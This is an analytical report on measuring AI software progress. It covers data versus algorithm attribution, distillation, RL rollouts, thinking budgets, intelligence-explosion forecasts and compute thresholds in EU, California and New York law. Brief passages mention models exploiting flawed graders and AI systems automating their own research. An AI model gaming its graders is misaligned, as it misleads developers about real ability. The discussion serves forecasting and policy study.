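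More recent figures show how large the market for expert work has become, but they don't separate environments from other services. Mercor, which supplies experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of this, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and researchers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate to teach and grade models. At that rate, a $2,000 task pays for five hours of a lawyer's time.

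Mercor has also moved into environments by buying the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some of that money buys environments, but there is no separate estimate of how much.

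An environment is mostly data by the origin test, because its value comes from the contractors' knowledge of the work and of what a good result looks like. The removal test is as unclear here as it was for mathematics problems, because the contractors' tasks and the method that learns from scored attempts are each of little use without the other.

### Text that a model rewrites

Developers can also have a model rephrase existing documents before pretraining, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 (Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). If the model adds no information, the facts still come from the people who wrote the originals, so the result is data by the origin test.

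By the removal test, the extra gain comes from the rewriting procedure instead. Without the rewriting, the developer can still train on the original text and loses only that gain. Another developer could apply the same procedure to other documents, which makes it look like an algorithm. The spending test gives a third answer, compute, because the main expense is generating the new text.

When a strong model rewrites text, it may correct errors or add an explanation it learned elsewhere. To that extent, a new model trained on the rewritten text is also learning from the rewriting model, as in distillation.

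### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning, using Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for both. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples it had prepared with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench in the table is a set of programming problems.

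| Benchmark | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is an economical way to make a small model strong, while reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous compute and may still give a worse result. But it also concludes that exceeding the existing level of ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

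The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, the much larger teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation is better for the same total compute. The result also depends on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe at the time, and later recipes may do better on a model of this size. A developer can also use both methods, and DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the student substantially.

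R1's reasoning is data for the student because it comes from outside the student. But R1 learned to reason that way partly through reinforcement learning, so tracing the information back one step further gives some of the credit to an algorithm. Another step leads to the people who wrote the problems and the pretraining text, and the origin test has no natural stopping point.

The spending test has the same difficulty. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. If the developer trains the teacher only to make this student, the two together take 103% of the teacher's training compute, so distillation saves no training compute. If the teacher has ten such students, the average is 13% per student. The apparent efficiency of distillation therefore depends on how many students the teacher's training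 compute is divided among.

Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, GPT-4.5's better pretraining contributed to o3's scores, even though o3's own pretraining loss was close to GPT-4o's. That part of the gain would come from a larger pretraining run, but someone comparing losses and scores would attribute it to post-training, and someone looking at what o3 trained on would attribute it to data.

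### The case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. Forecasters often measure the contribution of compute and call everything left over "algorithmic". Millidge wants forecasters to treat data as a separate term, because the remainder includes a shift from mostly unfiltered web pages to text designed for tasks developers care about.

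One of Millidge's examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to data. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't hold compute fixed, since Qwen3 was also trained on more data. Millidge acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on experience in the field, without detailed measurements.

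Millidge counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among the few recent major algorithmic improvements, but attributes part of its success to better training data. That data produced models that succeeded at some tasks before reinforcement learning began, which gave the method successes to reinforce.

Experiments with older methods support part of this view. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested changes to the design and training of language models. Most produced small gains that were the same at every scale. Together these gains came to less than 10×, roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels. But most of the remainder came from the transformer and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, so the result doesn't show that better data produced the rest of the improvement. The study also covers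 only the period before reasoning models.

### Byrnes's categories and the reply

Byrnes agrees that data has contributed a lot, but divides progress more finely. He has five categories:

- the core learning algorithm, such as the network's architecture
- changes that let a model handle much longer texts
- software tuned to particular hardware
- data, including experts' work, synthetic text and distillation
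- changes that he thinks don't fit a measure of efficiency, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, long reasoning and tools

While a model is learning from a rollout's score, the rollout is part of the algorithm. It also becomes data if a developer gives its text to another model.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of the improvement, better learning algorithms for 5×, tuned software for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Without the hardware, the improvement would be 100×, and data would be the largest part of it, at 45% on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes offers this split as a plausible guess and says he is far from an expert on the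 subject.

A commenter on his post objected to the categories on three grounds:

1. Reinforcement learning can be measured as a gain in efficiency, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one that lacks it.
2. Synthetic data is the product of an algorithm. If AlphaGo Zero's games count as algorithmic progress, then so should the text that a language model generates for training.
3. The new tasks were useless until someone had invented a method that could learn from them, so their benefit isn't independent of the method.

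The first objection holds only for benchmark results that a larger model could also reach without reinforcement learning. If no feasible amount of pretraining would give the same result, there is nothing to compare. Byrnes replied that he was examining particular claims about training efficiency and didn't mean to suggest that the other changes were unimportant.

The second objection works well for Go but less well for language models. AlphaGo Zero began with no human games, but a language model's synthetic text draws on what it learned from human writing, and its tasks usually come from people. The algorithm selects and recombines that information.

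The third objection is correct, but the reverse is equally true, because the method was useless until someone had tasks for it and a base model that could sometimes solve them.

The commenter also argued that inventing distillation improves small models only once, after which they should improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case in which one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a 100-billion-parameter model and another distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into a 40-billion-parameter one. The two small models might perform equally well, although the distillation method hasn't changed. The commenter accepted that this is largely an improvement in data but thought that training on a teacher's reasoning might still count as algorithmic, so their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

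Ho avoids the question by using "software progress" for both data and algorithms. This works well for measuring the total, but it combines inputs that may grow at different rates. Ho has to separate them again when he discusses whether automated AI research could lead to runaway progress. He suggests that a shortage of training compute might limit new algorithms more than it limits improvements in data, and that building better environments might even be enough to cause runaway progress.

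### Why the shares depend on the order

In an invented example, a developer can improve a model with a new training method, a new set of tasks, or both. Without the new method, the developer can still train the model to imitate solutions to the new tasks. Without the new tasks, it can use the new method on an old set of easy problems. The model's benchmark scores are:

| | Without the new tasks | With the new tasks |
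|---|---|---|
| Without the new method | 20 | 30 |
| With the new method | 22 | 60 |

The split of the 40-point gain between the method and the tasks depends on which is added first, as it does with pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the developer adds the method first, it contributes 2 points and the tasks contribute 38, but if the tasks come first, they contribute 10 and the method contributes 30. Subtracting the 2 points from the method alone and the 10 from the tasks alone leaves 28 that require both.

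The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding the ingredients. Here the method gets (2 + 30) / 2 = 16 points and the tasks get (38 + 10) / 2 = 24, which splits the 28 shared points equally. Nothing about the model makes an equal split more accurate than any other, though it may be a fair way for two partners to divide a profit.

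The average also depends on how one divides the ingredients. Suppose the tasks consist of problems and graders, and neither has any effect without the other. If they count as separate ingredients, the Shapley value gives the method 11.3 points and the problems and graders 14.3 each. Together, the tasks now get 28.7 points instead of 24, although every score is the same as before.

Converting the points into compute makes the disagreement much larger. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises this benchmark by 10 points, the method's 2 points correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6×, its 30 points to 1,000×, and the Shapley average of 16 points to 40×. Two researchers could agree on all four scores and still report estimates of algorithmic progress that differ by a factor of more than 600.

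Millidge proposes an experiment that would show how much the order matters in pretraining. A researcher would train four models with equal compute, pairing a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe with data from each of those years. If the gain from changing both recipe and data is about the sum of the gains from changing each alone, the order hardly matters, and the share due to data has a reasonably definite value. This may be roughly true of pretraining, since better text can still improve a model trained with an old recipe, but it is unlikely for reinforcement learning, because the method has no effect without tasks.

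The value of a task also depends on the base model. People Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The same hard task can therefore be useless at the start of a training run, valuable in the middle and nearly useless by the end.

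### Questions that still have answers

The size of the total gain doesn't depend on the order. In the example it is 40 points, whichever ingredient gets the credit.

A developer deciding whether to add one ingredient can also get a definite answer, because the other ingredients are already in place. If the developer in the example already has the new method, buying the tasks raises the score from 22 to 60. The developer can check this before buying many tasks by training one model with a sample of them and one without. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that companies building models now run such comparisons and calculate the return on the data they buy. Some have stopped using suppliers whose data was disorganised.

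The same purchase may be worth much less to a developer without the new method, which would gain only 10 points from the tasks. This difference could affect how much a supplier can charge each customer, and it also determines who benefits from a leak. Huxiu reports that Mercor suffered a breach of 4 terabytes of data and that Meta suspended its work with the company. If the stolen data included the tasks in the example, a competitor that already had the method could gain 38 points from them. Publishing the method would mainly help competitors that already have the tasks, which would gain 30 points, compared with 2 for those that don't.

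Forecasters can also ask which ingredient is limiting progress at a given time. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly pointed to quality control as the bottleneck for environments. Experts were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to manage them, make sure they weren't just using language models to do the work, and stop models from exploiting the graders. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for testing models, suggests how easily faults get through. Huxiu reports that a check of 138 of the problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them, and that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. If good tasks are scarce, a better way to check them could speed up progress more than a better training algorithm, even if the algorithm produced most of the earlier gains.

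## How rollouts and thinking time distort estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters often want a single number for software progress, the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year. Published estimates that count data and algorithms together still range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. Scarce evidence explains part of this range. Much of the rest comes from differences in what each estimate counts, and reinforcement learning and longer thinking have widened those differences.

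### Two ways to estimate the rate

One method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score. The researcher chooses a score, lists the models that have reached it, and keeps each one that used less compute than all earlier ones. The slope of a line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic axis, gives the yearly rate of software progress. For example, if the first model to score 60 took 10^25 operations to train, and the least compute used to reach that score a year later was 10^24 operations, the estimated rate is 10× a year.

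This method needs few assumptions, but each line passes through only a handful of models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter that this rate, compounded over a year, would mean progress of 5^12, or about 244 million times. The gap in compute probably reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of progress.

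The other method fits a formula to compute, ability and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a capability index to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and then assumed:

- capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from 12 Llama models, because Meta varied model size within each family and changed little else. They could then calculate b for any other model whose training compute they knew. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k converts that rise into compute.

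Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. With rounded figures, their calculation works like this:

1. The horizon doubled every seven months, which is 3.3× a year.
2. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.454. For the horizon to grow 3.3×, effective compute therefore has to grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14×.
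3. Actual training compute grew about 4× a year, which leaves 3.5× for software.

An exponent of 0.35 would have given about 7.5× a year, and an exponent of 0.6 about 1.8×. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how two families of models happened to scale.

### Estimates since 2024

The often-quoted figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard texts for testing language models, and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Their formula assumed that all developers had equally good software at the same time, which Ho now calls clearly false. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

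Aaron Scher applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Scher drew a line for each of several scores on a benchmark index. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted most was about 60× a year.

Two newer estimates come from training small models. In a 2026 post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analysed a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, both from 2019 to 2025.

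| Estimate | Rate per year | Range | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | All post-training |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025: main formula | 6× | 2–50× | Most post-training compute, thinking time, distilled models |
| The same study: fixed scores | 10× | 2–400× | Most post-training compute, thinking time |
| MIRI, 2025: Scher's overall guess | 20× | 2–200× | Most post-training compute, thinking time |
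| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× | Most post-training compute, thinking time |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | Thinking time |
| Gundlach, 2026 | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data | none given | Post-training, gains that need large scale |
| Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Post-training, synthetic data, gains that need large scale |

Ho's guess is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, but Ho warns that the guess might change from day to day.

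The last two estimates are the lowest, and they describe a different situation. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, about a hundred-thousandth of what Olmo 3's pretraining took. They also found that over six years, better data alone was worth 12.0× and better recipes alone 3.7×. Multiplying these gives 44×, but changing both together was worth only about 15×. Multiplying separately measured improvements can therefore greatly overestimate the total.

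### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the main evidence against this. Gundlach and colleagues began with *ablations*, in which they removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it encodes the position of each token, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an older type of network, gives 21.7×, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

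They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. At the lower end, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss. At the upper end it needed 26 times as much. (A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29.) The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute C increases:

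- Transformer: loss above the floor is proportional to C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss above the floor is proportional to C^−0.067

The ratio of the exponents is 1.39, so when a developer gives the Transformer 10 times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much (10^1.39) to match its performance. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, even if nobody invents anything new.

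Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, all the improvements they considered give a combined gain of 3,360×. The Transformer accounts for 352× and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data for 3.7×, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20×. Part of the rapid yearly progress that earlier studies measured may therefore have come from developers using more compute, which increased the gains from the same two inventions.

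According to Ho, the LSTM runs in the first version used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation to 2023 models spans at least five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains Transformers with more compute every year and gives each one a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about 2× that of ordinary Transformers, so the rate measured against ordinary Transformers is zero.

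The experiments don't cover reinforcement learning or reasoning models. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026), James Tillman thinks that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards probably also helps large models more than small ones, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Tang and colleagues' comparison of two base models also suggests this. But nobody has published a curve showing how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale, and Tillman considers the evidence inconclusive.

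### Loss, unreported rollouts and missing teachers

Estimates of algorithmic progress based on pretraining loss exclude gains made after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, although o3 scores far higher on benchmarks. If OpenAI used similar pretraining compute for both, a loss-based estimate would show almost no software progress between them. This omission hardly matters for a study that ends in 2023, but forecasters who apply its 3× estimate to reasoning models leave out much of the progress since then.

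*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with the best post-trained models at each level of pretraining compute. The gap between them varies with the task, so adding a fixed allowance for post-training wouldn't correct estimates of algorithmic progress. An allowance that suits mathematics may be wrong for general knowledge.

Estimates that use benchmark scores have the opposite problem. They include the benefits of reinforcement learning but usually leave out its compute, because few developers publish it. In a hypothetical example, a model takes 10^25 operations to pretrain and has no reinforcement learning. A year later, a second model reaches the same score with 10^24 operations of pretraining and 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Counting only pretraining gives 10× progress, when the real figure is 5×.

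Leaving out reinforcement learning compute causes only a small error for many models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as its pretraining. The error reaches a factor of two when the two stages use equal compute, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, and grows further when reinforcement learning uses more than pretraining. The omission distorts the yearly rate only while reinforcement learning's share of compute is changing. If both models in the example had spent half their compute on reinforcement learning, leaving it out would have halved both totals, and their ratio would still have been correct.

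Without the missing figures, researchers also can't measure how quickly reinforcement learning itself is becoming more efficient. Ho found too little public data to fit a trend. The main post-training estimate Ho knows of is Anthropic's figure of 3× a year, which the company calls informal and doesn't explain.

Distillation makes progress look faster in a similar way, because the usual count omits the teacher's training compute. If a student matches its teacher a year later with a tenth of the training compute, the gain appears to be 10×. Counting all of the teacher's compute removes the gain. If that compute is instead divided among ten students, the gain is 5×.

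Whether the teacher should count depends on the question. Scher is mainly interested in *catch-up* progress, meaning how soon other developers can reach an ability that already exists. They can often learn from existing models, so Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled ones. But a company trying to build the most capable model has no stronger teacher. A rate of 20× for catching up may therefore be far too high for progress at the frontier.

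### The thinking budget

The largest distortion may come from comparing models that think for different lengths of time. Most recent estimates use scores from whatever setting evaluators happened to test, which for reasoning models is often the highest. Ho, Denain and colleagues, for instance, compare these reasoning-model scores with scores from models that answer directly.

In an invented example, an older model scores 45, and models of its kind gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A newer model has the same training compute. It scores 50 with short reasoning and 65 with long reasoning. Its compute-equivalent gain is then:

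- with short reasoning: 10^((50 − 45) / 10) = 10^0.5, or about 3.2×
- with long reasoning: 10^((65 − 45) / 10) = 10^2, or 100×

If the two models came out a year apart, a researcher could report software progress of either 3.2× or 100× a year, depending only on how many tokens the newer model is allowed to write. Training compute and methods are the same in both calculations.

Ho and Berg's estimate of 10× for early reasoning models measures the same kind of gain. If developers introduce long reasoning one year and then hold its length steady, yearly estimates of progress will jump once and then fall back. A forecaster who extrapolates the jump will predict far too much progress.

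Scher doesn't consider this a serious problem for judging whether someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Running a model usually costs little compared with what such a person could spend, so it matters more whether the model can do the task at all. The argument is weaker for ordinary business use, where a task may not be worth automating if running the model costs more than paying a human worker.

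### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to give every model the same inference budget. This removes the unfair comparison, but the result then depends on the budget chosen. A small budget hides much of the gain from reinforcement learning, because the training taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. A budget in tokens also favours large models, which use more computation per token, so operations or dollars would be a better unit.

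A researcher can avoid choosing one budget by measuring a surface, with training compute on one axis, inference compute on the other and the score as the height. Suppose that in the example above, the older model gains 2 points each time its thinking budget grows tenfold, while the newer one gains 7.5:

| Tokens per answer | Older model | Newer model | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 50 | 3.2× |
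| 10,000 | 47 | 57.5 | 11× |
| 100,000 | 49 | 65 | 40× |

The gain is below 100× when both models have the same token budget. The 100× figure compares the newer model at 100,000 tokens with the older one at 1,000, and this difference in budgets inflates the gain by a factor of 2.5. The remaining 40× is real, but only for users who pay for the long answers.

The surface is the most informative of these corrections and the hardest to produce. It requires several models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, each tested at several budgets. Few groups outside the leading developers could pay for this at a useful scale. The surface also can't always be used to measure the gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the older method levels off below the newer model's score, no amount of compute would let it match that score, so the gain is undefined.

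Researchers could also count all the compute that went into a model, including rollouts, discarded attempts and a share of any teacher model's compute. This approach suits questions about frontier models, where someone has to pay for every stage. It requires developers to publish the figures and researchers to agree on how to divide a teacher's compute among its students. GPU-hours on a stated type of chip would be a better unit than operations, which understate the hardware time that rollouts take.

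The last correction is to measure the cost of a completed task instead of compute. This is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $10 per completed task, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs only $5. This works if the user can recognise failures cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes a similar approach to benchmarks and estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5–10 a year. It recommends that evaluators publish what each test cost to run.

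Prices capture thinking time well, but they also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips, and they may not cover the cost of training. After limiting the comparison to open models and removing the fall in hardware prices, *The Price of Progress* attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists this figure alongside the 3× from 2024 and a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 2024 study measured the compute needed to pretrain a model, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running one. These could easily diverge, for instance if developers trained smaller models for longer.

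### AI that speeds up its own research

Some forecasters expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve themselves at an accelerating pace, even without more computing hardware. They often measure progress in effective compute. The AI Futures Project's model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), uses it to set the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company.

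A millionfold increase equals 6 years of software progress at 10× a year, about 13 years at 3×, or 29 years at 1.6×. The same forecast can therefore seem ambitious or almost unbelievable, depending on which estimate of past progress the reader accepts.

The past rate of software progress also affects whether an explosion seems possible. Forecasters use a parameter r, defined so that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Improvements in AI researchers lead to even faster improvements if r is above 1, while progress slows down if r is below 1. If cumulative research effort has tripled every year, software progress of 3× a year gives an r of 1, and 10× a year gives log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1. Ho notes that some earlier analyses assumed 3×, and that a higher rate makes an explosion more likely.

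By contrast, gains that grow with scale would lower r, because training compute would rise only slowly during an explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, from 2.1 to 1.05 in the example, almost back to the threshold.

Tillman's calculation supports a slowdown of about this size. According to figures from the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months as budgets grew. Had budgets stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have halved every 13 months. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the Transformer, so progress would be much slower in a period without a comparable invention.

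But Tillman also says the same evidence could make an explosion more likely. Some improvements are hard to notice until models are large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew. If automated research begins when companies have far larger computers than today's, it may find many improvements that nobody can detect now.

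Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available for experiments is what limits software progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Adding human researchers as a second input reduces the effect only slightly, to about 45%. They acknowledge that their main assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecasts can't be used as evidence against one.

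Ho observed in February 2026 that model abilities had improved over the previous year while training compute had grown little, which seems to show that rapid progress is possible without much more of it. But some of that progress came from reasoning models thinking for longer, which takes more compute for every answer. A forecaster who uses the 100× from the invented example, instead of the 3.2×, assumes that software alone can repeat a gain that partly came from using more hardware. During an explosion, the automated researchers' thinking would compete with experiments and training for the same chips.

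Better environments are the most plausible way around the limit on training compute, and Ho thinks they might be enough for an explosion. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's related point that automated researchers could find many improvements in data just by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

People currently build many environments from things that experts already know or have made, for instance by asking a model to recreate an existing program. Forethought argues that once models surpass the experts, they will have to invent harder tasks themselves. It expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. The author would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. The argument is strongest for mathematics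 and code. The choice of which research project to pursue is much harder to grade, and developers already struggle to stop models from exploiting flawed graders.

A model learns from an environment only by generating rollouts in it, so training would require compute even with an unlimited supply of good environments. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute per task, training on a million new tasks would cost $2.4 billion, even if AI wrote the tasks for free. To lower that cost, automated researchers would have to find tasks from which models learn more per rollout, or training methods that need fewer rollouts. Nobody has published a measurement of how quickly either is improving.

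## How laws and proposed limits count this compute

Leaving rollouts out of a model's training compute causes forecasters to misjudge the rate of progress, and may lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a law doesn't apply to its model. The European Union, California and New York use training compute to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

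### The European count

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Providers can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

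A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or expecting to reach it, and must explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that plans a large reinforcement learning run therefore has to include the run's compute in its forecast.

The Act's preamble says that the total covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This includes both generating reinforcement learning rollouts and training on them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises the test more narrowly, as all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Read literally, this would exclude groups of rollouts with identical rewards, because the model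 learns nothing from them. The preamble covers them because the developer generated them to improve the model.

Technology's Legal Edge reports that the total for a distilled model includes the compute that went into the original. This prevents developers from using distillation to avoid a limit, but a company that trains on a competitor's outputs may be unable to find out how much compute the competitor used.

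The European Commission (2025) also treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute from successive rounds of reinforcement learning is added together. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took well under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, so another company could have turned the same base model into a reasoning model while staying far below that threshold.

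### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

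| | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Rollouts and the updates from them | Included | Included as reinforcement learning |
| Generating other synthetic data | Included | Not mentioned |
| A distilled model's teacher | Included | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' requests | Excluded | Excluded |

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required compute costs of more than $100 million as well. Under that bill, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for distilling it cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that modelled the Act on California's law, so the amended Act probably treats rollouts, synthetic data and use the same way California's does.

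Crossing the compute threshold in California or New York doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both states' laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### A model close to the line

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. By the rules of thumb for inference and training compute, generating the rollouts takes a quarter of the reinforcement learning operations, or 1.25 × 10^25. Users' requests take 3.6 × 10^26 operations in the first year.

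| What goes into the total | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Pretraining and updates | 9.75 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Pretraining, updates and generating rollouts | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| All of these and a year of use | 4.7 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In the EU, pretraining alone puts the model over the threshold. In California, the third row is the natural reading because reinforcement learning requires rollouts, so the model is a frontier model. But if the developer had generated the same rollouts with an earlier model, saved them and used them for imitation, it could argue that generating them was data preparation, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Without the compute used to generate them, the total would be 9.75 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

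The developer then uses 10^24 operations to distil the model into a smaller one. The EU adds the teacher's compute to the student's, so the student also exceeds 10^25. SB 53 counts the teacher's compute only if the student is a "material modification" of the teacher, which is doubtful for a new model with its own parameters. New York's original clause might not have covered the student either, because it set a $5 million minimum. Olmo 3's pretraining also took about 10^24 operations and would cost roughly $2 million.

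No reading of these laws supports the fourth row. A threshold that counted use would also be odd, because two identical models would have different legal status if one had more customers.

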